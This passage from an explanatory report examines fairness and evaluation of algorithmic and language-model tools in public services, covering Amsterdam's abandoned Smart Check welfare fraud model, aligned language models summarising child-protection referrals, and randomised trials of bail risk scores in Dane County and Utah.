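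Some people would call that fair, because the court judges everyone by the same standard. Green replies that base rates can differ because of past and present discrimination, and he thinks they do for Black and white defendants in the United States, even after allowing for bias in arrests. In his view, a court that jails people based on these differences punishes Black communities for conditions that others unjustly imposed on them.

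Green proposes three steps for anyone worried about inequality in a decision.

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness methods are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms that would reduce the differences themselves or the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision.
3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms, without assuming that it will.

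For pretrial release, reforms of the first kind include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, which Green says reduce crime. Reforms of the second kind include jailing fewer people before trial and giving high-risk defendants support, which an algorithm might help direct. Several states already use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster, which Green also favours.

Green calls this an escape from the "impossibility of fairness". The mathematical conflict remains as long as base rates differ and the tool raises false alarms, but its consequences can be much smaller. In the example based on Chouldechova's formula, people in the second group who would not have reoffended spent an average of 3.2 months longer in custody. If the court cut the penalty for flagged people from 12 months to one, the difference would fall to about eight days, even though the score stayed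 the same.

Green reports that several places have stopped seeking detention for people accused of misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have seen no increase in reoffending. He also cites research in which detention reduced crime in the short term but made defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect. These findings are encouraging, but a steady rate of reoffending after a reform doesn't prove that the reform had no effect, because other things may have changed too. The reforms also excluded people accused of violent felonies, whose mistaken release could do the most harm.

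Better schools and housing will take years to affect base rates, and Green accepts that no single reform would solve the problems of pretrial detention. Changing the response to a high score can be much quicker. A child welfare agency could respond to some high scores by offering childcare or help with rent instead of sending an investigator. A false alarm would then cost the agency money but do the family little harm. But when a child may be in immediate danger, an offer that the parents can refuse isn't enough, and the agency still has to decide which homes to visit.

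## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam applied most of these methods to Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The fullest accounts are a technical analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and a narrative, Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Both come from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists its code and documents. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals.

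### The decision and the model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. This may delay payments. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong.

Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of its investigations. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

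Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a childcare benefits scandal that involved an algorithm. Rotterdam had scored welfare recipients partly on age, gender and command of Dutch, and suspended its model after journalists found it was biased. Amsterdam itself had once used a scorecard that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

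Smart Check's developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the facts it uses, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

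The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "worth investigating", a label the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. More than half of the training cases had the label, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Advice from experts and welfare recipients

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The city also assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights.

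In late 2021 the developers presented their plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists three objections.

| Objection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Treating age and similar facts as signs of fraud is discriminatory | The developers removed age and some other facts |
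| Processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities is disproportionate | The developers took more care to show that they used the data responsibly |
| The city uses algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control | The city published an entry in the register, but told the elected city council about the pilot only in the month it was due to start |

Openresearch.amsterdam describes the welfare recipients' role as meaningful participation. The recipients did improve the model, but the city didn't accept their main advice, which was to abandon it.

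### Choosing a definition of fairness

Lighthouse Reports compared the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| All applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

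The model looks harsher on Dutch applicants by the second measure and harsher on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third, called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because an agency can calculate it by investigating only the people it flags.

But wrongly flagging an equal share of each group's applicants doesn't guarantee equal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled worth investigating. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to 13.7%, the Dutch figure, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who weren't worth investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

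### Correcting the bias

In May 2022 the city tested the first model on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few agencies do before they introduce a tool, and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

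The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Suppose there are 100 Western cases, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them worth investigating. A simple form of reweighting counts each case worth investigating as 1.25 cases if it is Western and 0.83 if it is non-Western, and swaps these weights for the remaining cases. Each group then has a weighted total of about 50 cases worth investigating, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with nationality as signs of a problem.

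In testing, reweighting removed almost all of the difference by nationality. But it widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and made the model less fair to full-time parents. The developers did not try to correct the bias against men. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on live applications.

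Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. He also thought officials were trying to perfect something they shouldn't be doing at all.

### What happened in the live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

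| Who made the selection | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in testing | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and those it flagged were hardly any more likely to have a real problem, so it missed both of the city's main goals.

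Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than in real life. Suppose they made up half of the training data but only 7% of live applications, and the two sets were otherwise alike. An application with a score of 0.56 would then have a 56% chance of being worth investigating in the training data, but only about a 9% chance in the pilot. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold from 0.56 to about 0.94. That would have reduced the number of flags, but wouldn't necessarily have removed the new bias.

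The bias is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gender bias also reversed, and the developers hadn't adjusted for gender. Some of the bias could be due to chance. If 800 women and 800 men had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance almost one time in five. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would occur about one time in twenty.

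The city's own account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive. That uncertainty is reasonable for a pilot of this size. On performance, Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it uses results broken down by group, while the city's summary gives no figures. The Lighthouse analysis also has weaknesses, since the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no direct comparison between the two on the same applications, but Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model.

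In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be sure the model didn't discriminate. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted to test it for about another year. The city council accepted the decision the following April. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the tool had worked, the projected savings would have covered this in less than three months.

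### Why the project failed

De Zwart's warning about smaller groups supports the view that the fairness work was incomplete. The developers corrected for nationality but not gender, and never checked whether the model treated applicants with children differently. More checks might have revealed these biases earlier, but they wouldn't have made the model better at finding applications with real problems. Even if the pilot had wrongly flagged every group at the same rate, the city would still have investigated more people for little or no gain.

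Others could blame the target, because city staff judged which cases were "worth investigating", and a model trained on their judgements could learn their habits as well as the signs of a real problem. The bias tests have the same weakness, since staff also decide which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to clear women than men in the same situation, any selection method would seem to wrongly flag too many women. This might help explain why caseworkers and the pilot model showed the same pattern.

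The evidence doesn't show that the target was worthless, though. Some problems, such as undeclared savings, are matters of fact, and the poor threshold may explain part of the disappointing performance. The city could have tested the label with little work by asking two investigators to judge the same applications separately. If they often disagreed, the developers would have known that the model was learning from unreliable judgments.

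The Participation Council objected more basically that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, which would be 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot. A tool that found 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the other applicants would catch 38 fraudulent applications and raise 78 false alarms. Two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, even though its error rates were much lower than those of Smart Check's first version.

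A model that reduced needless investigations could still have helped applicants, even if fraud was rare. Investigators also look for honest mistakes, and caseworkers were already sending them many applications with nothing wrong. Smart Check increased the number of investigations instead, which made the council's objection much stronger after the pilot. When De Zwart advised the city to stop in early November 2023, he similarly argued that it hadn't shown the tool was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

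Dutch equality law applies a similar test. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that a seemingly neutral practice that particularly disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way to achieve it. The practice must also be proportionate, and there must be no less intrusive method available. Weerts concludes that fairness measures and technical corrections can never be enough on their own to detect or prevent discrimination. A city that couldn't show its model worked better than caseworkers would struggle to argue that any disadvantage the model caused was necessary.

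The project's defenders can fairly say that the pilot served its purpose, because the city tested the model on a limited number of people, published information about it, and stopped when it found that the model didn't work. Many governments have done much worse. But the pilot exposed real applicants to investigation more than a year after the Participation Council had advised against it. De Koning's extra year of testing could have settled some of the doubts about bias, and the city could have run it like the first test, without consequences for applicants.

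The pilot figures best support the objection that the tool's benefits didn't justify its use. They also show that the fairness work was incomplete, but finishing it wouldn't have provided the missing benefit. The objection to the target is plausible but unproven.

### What the city has done since

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers choose which applications to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that this process is biased too. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes other safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The city also planned to reduce fines and to treat an application as a request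 for help. These changes could make mistakes less harmful, but the letter doesn't give figures on whether caseworkers still wrongly flag some groups more often.

The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that it wasn't working properly. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) requires the council's successor, which has up to twelve seats, to give at least six of them to clients or representatives of their organisations.

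Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. But the city hasn't given up algorithms. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), written the month before the project ended, the city's executive rejected a ban and promised that high-risk algorithms would need its approval.

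According to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry, the city has used an algorithm since July 2025 to pick out requests that qualify for tax relief, and an employee makes the final decision. Another tool automatically grants about 5% of applications for a benefit for self-employed people, if the applicants' answers match other records and they expect to earn enough again within six months. Both tools identify people the city can help. De Zwart has suggested also searching for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

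## Judge aligned language models used for the same decisions

Some agencies now use general language models, the technology behind chatbots, for decisions that might once have relied on a risk score. Developers train these models to be helpful and honest and to avoid causing harm. This training doesn't test whether a model is good at a particular decision, but an official could easily assume that an "aligned" model needs less checking than a fraud score.

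### Case files and referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults (*DBS barring referral guidance*). *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that DBS caseworkers now get an AI summary with each referral that arrives online. About 16 people handle roughly 1,200 referrals a month, and they still make every decision. DBS tested the tool on invented data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones, but has published no accuracy figure.

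Automated checks test whether the retrieved passages support the summary. Illingworth points out that a summary could pass even if the software had missed a crucial page. The 140 real cases are too few to rule out such omissions. Even if none of those summaries had a serious omission, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, or about 25 referrals a month.

Errors can also enter the file earlier. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) encourages more social care services to use AI. *Street-Level AI* (2025) and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) examine language models for prioritising people in homeless services.

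In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. A family usually has a plan listing activities, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes on everything that happens. The researchers asked a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 whether each note showed progress on an activity in the plan. The model ran on their own computers, which protected the families' privacy. One researcher also labelled all 6,031 notes from 100 families by hand, consulting two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

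They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80.4% of notes. Chance alone would have produced about 50.5%, so kappa was 0.299 / 0.495, or 0.60.

| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
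|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did worse on longer cases, which were the ones the agency most wanted to understand. A stronger model might avoid some of the errors, such as failing to recognise a hospital's initials. Other errors occurred because the researchers had removed names, so the model couldn't tell which parent a note was about.

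But some of the difficulty came from the question itself. One plan called for the agency to get separated parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. The researchers from the agency said that managers might not count this as progress, although caseworkers often do such things to build trust. In the longest cases, new problems such as drug use or an arrest made the plan out of date. Even a model that labelled every note correctly would then be tracking goals that no longer mattered, just as a risk score can accurately predict the wrong target.

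### How developers align a model

A language model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Developers then adjust its behaviour, often by asking people to compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to score answers so that its scores match people's choices, commonly using this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also describes Constitutional AI, in which developers use written principles to generate training feedback.

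Both methods shape how a model behaves across many kinds of conversations. They can make it more polite, for example, or less willing to help someone conceal abuse. But someone who compares two summaries of a child's file without reading the file can only judge which one is clearer or sounds more careful. A principle such as "avoid harm" also contains no information about how often children in a given situation are injured, or whether an investigation would protect them.

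### How far pressure changes a model's advice

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how alignment limits the advice models give. Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each a choice between an option that fitted developers' stated values and a defensible alternative. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or carry on while monitoring the contamination.

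Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, then did the same under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition from rivals. A reversal means that a model favoured the first option, such as halting production, when the wording was neutral but chose the alternative in most of its answers under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the option that fitted developers' values | Reversals under pressure |
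|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

Neither commercial model reversed its advice on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on dilemmas about harm to third parties, where GPT reversed its advice in seven of nine tests and Claude in one.

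Park treats alignment as a budget that limits how far instructions can move a model from its usual answers. If a model chooses an option with probability p, the smallest budget that could bring it to even odds is

κ = −½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's kappa. It is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a nearly certain answer is much harder to change. Pressure reversed the aligned Llama model's answer in two of the four dilemmas with a required budget below 0.3, but in none of the nine with a required budget above 1.0.

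Park's conclusion that better prompts can't solve this problem is stronger than the evidence allows, because the prompts were deliberately simple and described pressures on a company, not a policy it had adopted for good reasons. The comparison between the two Llama models also doesn't separate the effects of alignment from those of training to follow instructions. Before this training, the model chose between the options almost evenly overall, so a small influence could change its choice. And a model that still recommends halting production when the company is short of money may be giving good advice.

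If a language model recommends investigating every report of neglect because that seems safest, its recommendations have the same net benefit as flagging everyone, however well it explains them. An agency can check for this by testing the model on some reports that the agency has good reason to dismiss.

In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama models to rank five groups of interests in eight business decisions. The model put shareholders first in 69% of its 400 rankings before alignment training and in 28% afterwards, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. The total distance from equal weighting only fell from 0.32 to 0.30, so the training replaced one set of priorities with another.

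Other models may have different priorities, and business decisions are a poor guide to child welfare. Still, a county shouldn't assume that a vendor's model balances a child's safety against a family's privacy the way the county would.

### Matching a court and a bank

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, use "alignment" to mean that a model weighs evidence as the organisation using it does. They fitted one simple formula to an organisation's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases. Each formula gives every fact a weight, and they compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity:

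cos θ = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ × ‖β_model‖)

Suppose an organisation gives two facts weights of 3 and 1, while a model gives them 1 and 3. The similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10), or 0.6. A score of 1 means the weights are in the same proportions, and −1 means they are exactly opposed.

The first test used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models were scored on how similarly to the court they weighed the facts, and their scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. Models with higher similarity were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85. Telling a model which facts had mattered most to the court helped some of the worst performers. For example, GPT-5.4 nano's similarity rose from −0.21 to about 0.70.

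Accuracy here means agreement with the court, so it isn't surprising that models with weights similar to the court's did better. The result doesn't show that the court was right. Weller and Barkett also suggest that models can learn the court's published doctrine during their original training. Learning that way wouldn't help them predict an agency's unwritten habits.

The second test used a German credit dataset that Weller and Barkett treat as a record of past lending decisions. They compared five models on 600 applicants, half rated good risks and half bad. The models were right 44–54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.5% for a simple formula fitted to the ratings. The models' similarity to the lender's weights ranged from −0.25 to 0.06, and its apparent correlation with accuracy depended on a single model.

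| | DeepSeek-v3.2 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Applicants approved | 5.5% | 68.0% |
| Good risks approved, of 300 | 24 | 199 |
| Bad risks approved, of 300 | 9 | 209 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. Although the two models are similarly accurate, a lender using DeepSeek would turn away almost every applicant, while one using GPT-5.4 mini would approve more bad risks than good ones.

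The lender's past ratings also gave weight to personal status and sex, and to whether someone was a foreign worker. When Weller and Barkett told the models how the lender had weighted each fact, the models gave more weight to facts such as the length of the loan. But four of the five gave less weight to foreign-worker status, and none gave it more.

Alignment training may have taught the models to resist discrimination. Weller and Barkett say they can't yet distinguish this from a general inability to adopt an organisation's policy. Language models may also be poorly suited to the task. If the models were resisting discrimination, their training prevented one kind of unfairness without making them good judges of credit. Neither test used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

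### Objections to the idea of alignment

Some critics think the problems with value alignment start with how researchers use the word "values". In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

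These percentages are rough. The researchers chose widely cited papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works. Most of those four works were about training with human feedback, so the sample was likely to contain a lot about preferences. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a kappa of only 0.22. Developers can also make a model less abusive without a theory of value, but an agency told that a model is "aligned" still needs to ask what it is aligned with.

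*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. On this account, a system can go wrong because its objective is a poor stand-in for the real goal, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people to the detriment of others. The first is the proxy problem again. The lack of an accuracy figure for the barring summaries is an example of the second. The third could arise if a county wanted to close cases quickly and a family wanted help for longer.

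In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences leave out the reasons for a choice. A parent might accept a parenting course because it seems useful or because they fear losing a child, and a record of the choice would look the same. They also think written principles are too vague about what counts as a value and how to apply it in a new situation. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent how values relate to one another and to people's social lives.

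One could reply that written principles can include reasons, and that courts apply laws written in ordinary language. Edelman and colleagues describe their alternative as "still mostly theoretical". It might help an agency understand what families want, but it wouldn't show a screener which child is in danger.

Großmann argues that even well-aligned systems can do harm in combination. One example, from work by Ensign and others, is software that sends police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the software sends even more officers. Großmann also cites work by Shen and others in which teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that such studies don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned.

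The objection is still practical. Suppose employers start using language models to write barring referrals, and the number of referrals doubles to 2,400 a month. Each of the 16 caseworkers would go from about 75 referrals a month to 150 and have half as long for each, even if every model was honest and careful. Testing one model at a time would not reveal this extra workload.

Großmann also claims that alignment isn't solvable, but this matters less here because the claim concerns general guarantees for open-ended use. Großmann accepts that narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions. A county needs to know how often a model makes mistakes on the county's own cases, which doesn't require proof that the model will behave well everywhere.

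### Case detail and stated reasons

Language models have an advantage over risk scores because they can use details that nobody turned into a data field. A model that read the full notes might have noticed the mistake in the earlier example, where an assessor recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. The practitioners who worked with Moon and colleagues saw more promise in tools that trace how a case develops than in a single risk prediction. More detail doesn't guarantee a better forecast, though, as the language model's result in the Dutch birth contest showed.

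A model can also explain a recommendation in plain language and answer questions about it, but the explanation may not match what drove the recommendation. In the credit test, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, although Weller and Barkett found that the models' decisions generally relied less on protected characteristics than the lender's had.

A language model's explanation can still be useful if someone can check it. If the explanation is that a hospital letter describes a broken arm, a caseworker can read the letter. A short point score can't describe the broken arm, but it shows exactly how much each recorded fact counted.

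### Which earlier checks still apply

Several checks apply unchanged to language models. The agency still has to describe the decision, ask whether a forecast would settle it, and find out whether the action helps. It should also compare the model with simpler options and with spending the money on more staff. In the credit test, comparing the five models with the simple formula would have ruled them all out, because the formula beat the best of them by 18 percentage points. The agency can also use net benefit as before, as long as the model clearly recommends whether to act.

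Other checks need adapting because the agency didn't build the model and the model's answers are in words.

| Check | What is different | Adapted test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Nobody trained the model to predict a particular outcome for this decision | Choose an outcome close to the real goal and compare the model's advice on closed cases with it |
| Records | The training data may be secret and may include published test cases | Use unpublished cases, and count those whose outcomes past decisions hid |
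| Calibration | "High risk" has no fixed meaning | Ask for a probability and compare it with what happened |
| Fairness | Names and phrases in a file can reveal race or nationality | Change these details in copies of the same file and compare the advice |
| Reliability | Answers can vary between attempts and after an update | Repeat and reword the same cases, and rerun the tests after every update |

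Summaries need a separate test because they don't predict an outcome that can be checked. Experienced caseworkers could read the complete files without seeing the summaries and list every fact that might change the decision. The agency would then count how many of those facts each summary included. It would need to check about 600 summaries and find no serious omissions to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 had one. The Disclosure and Barring Service receives about that many referrals in half a month.

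## Test the tool together with the people who will use it

A forecast affects a family or a defendant only when someone acts on it. Staff may ignore the score, follow it when it is wrong, or respond to it with an action that doesn't help, and testing the model on old records won't show any of this. An agency therefore needs to compare what happens when its staff have the score with what happens when they don't.

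The test should measure the tool's effect on decisions separately from its effect on outcomes. If decisions barely change, the staff aren't using the tool. If decisions change but outcomes don't, the tool may be flagging the wrong people, or the action staff take may not work.

### Designs that can show an effect

Comparing results before and after launch is easy but unreliable. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell sharply after the state introduced a risk score in 2017, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the wider reforms that often accompany them. Better designs include a comparison group observed over the same period.

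| Design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show staff the score in a random half of cases | The effect of showing the score on decisions and outcomes | Seeing the score in one case may change how staff handle the next |
| Give the score to a random half of staff or offices | The effect of regular use | Staff differ from one another, so the trial needs many of them |
| Introduce the score in one office after another, in random order | The effect of regular use, even if a law changes midway | The comparison ends once every office has the score |
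| Compare cases just above and just below a threshold | The effect of being flagged, for those cases | It says little about cases far from the threshold |

People also use a tool differently as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with this change. For example, a nurse who sees alerts for half of her patients may tire of them more slowly than one who sees them for every patient. A trial that randomised patients would then overstate how useful the alerts would be if they were used for every patient.

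Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomly assigning some staff to have the tool throughout and some never to have it, while others gain or lose it at different times. Suppose staff in each group make 100 decisions in the tenth week.

| Staff | Good decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70 |
| Using it for the first time | 78 |
| Had it since the first week | 74 |
| Had it until now and just lost it | 66 |

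The tool adds eight good decisions at first, but repeated use takes away four of them. A simpler trial would show only the net gain of four, and the agency wouldn't know that retraining might recover the other four. The last row suggests that staff have also lost some of their own skill. The design requires a separate group for every start and stop date, so a small hotline probably couldn't run it.

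### A bail score in two states

A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest there, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. During the trial, the commissioner received the assessment's score only if the case number was even.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases. Commissioners accepted a signed promise in 74.8% of cases without the score and 74.4% with it. The score may have made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards riskier men, but these results were interim.

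Choices about whom to release could improve even if the number of releases stayed the same. Selective labels make this hard to check. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that random assignment can get around the problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 people.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, then offended | 200 | 170 |
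| Released without bail, did not offend | 500 | 510 |
| Required to post bail | 300 | 320 |

Because people were assigned to the two halves at random, both should contain about the same number who wouldn't offend if released without bail. With the score, commissioners release ten more of these people without bail, so they must require it unnecessarily from ten fewer. They also make 30 fewer mistaken releases, so the score prevents 40 errors in total. The researchers can work this out without knowing the total number of errors in either half.

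The real data showed no such improvement. Commissioners' decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases when they couldn't see it and 25% when they could, but their error rate did not change significantly. When they disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that automatically following either the tool or Llama 3, a language model they gave the same facts, would have led to more unnecessary bail.

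Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* reported the final results in January 2024. The score changed some decisions. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% were released on a signed promise with the score and 58% without it. But 28% of all people in the half with the score went on to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other half. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

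Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. Although the tool was developed from 1.5 million cases, it separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County. Bail also seemed to have little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post a small bail. Even a perfect forecast could have done little to improve outcomes, because the decision it informed rarely affected them.

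This also means that the Dane County results are good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a very small one. Suppose the score led commissioners to require bail from an extra 10% of people, without regard to whether bail would stop them from offending. If it stopped 5% of them, that would be about five people in every 1,000. A trial would need more than 100,000 people in each half to reliably detect an effect that small.

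The county planned to provide the score for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), without waiting for the final report four years later. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* summarises the disappointing results but still describes the tool as in use.

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows how much depends on the decision makers. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases in which judges worked from paper files, without a hearing. These judges were harsher than the tool. The tool recommended release but the judge required cash bail in 52.7% of cases decided without the score and 46.1% of those decided with it. The same tool, combined with different local rules, therefore moved judges towards release in Utah but often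 recommended bail where Dane County's commissioners would not have required it.

The published figures for Utah imply that about 16% of defendants were arrested again within two years when decisions were made without the score, and about 17% when they were made with it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Whether using the score improved decisions depends on how bad it is to demand bail from someone who doesn't need it. In the analysis by Imai, Shin and colleagues, decisions made with the score tend to look better the more harm a person attributes to cash bail.

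### Dropout warnings and extra advice

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system's final predictions, made in grade 8, had an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high risk.

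The state labels a pupil "high risk" if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin for error, is below 78.5%, and it advises schools to help these pupils first. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared pupils just below this threshold with those just above it. The two groups are nearly identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the threshold is probably due to the label.

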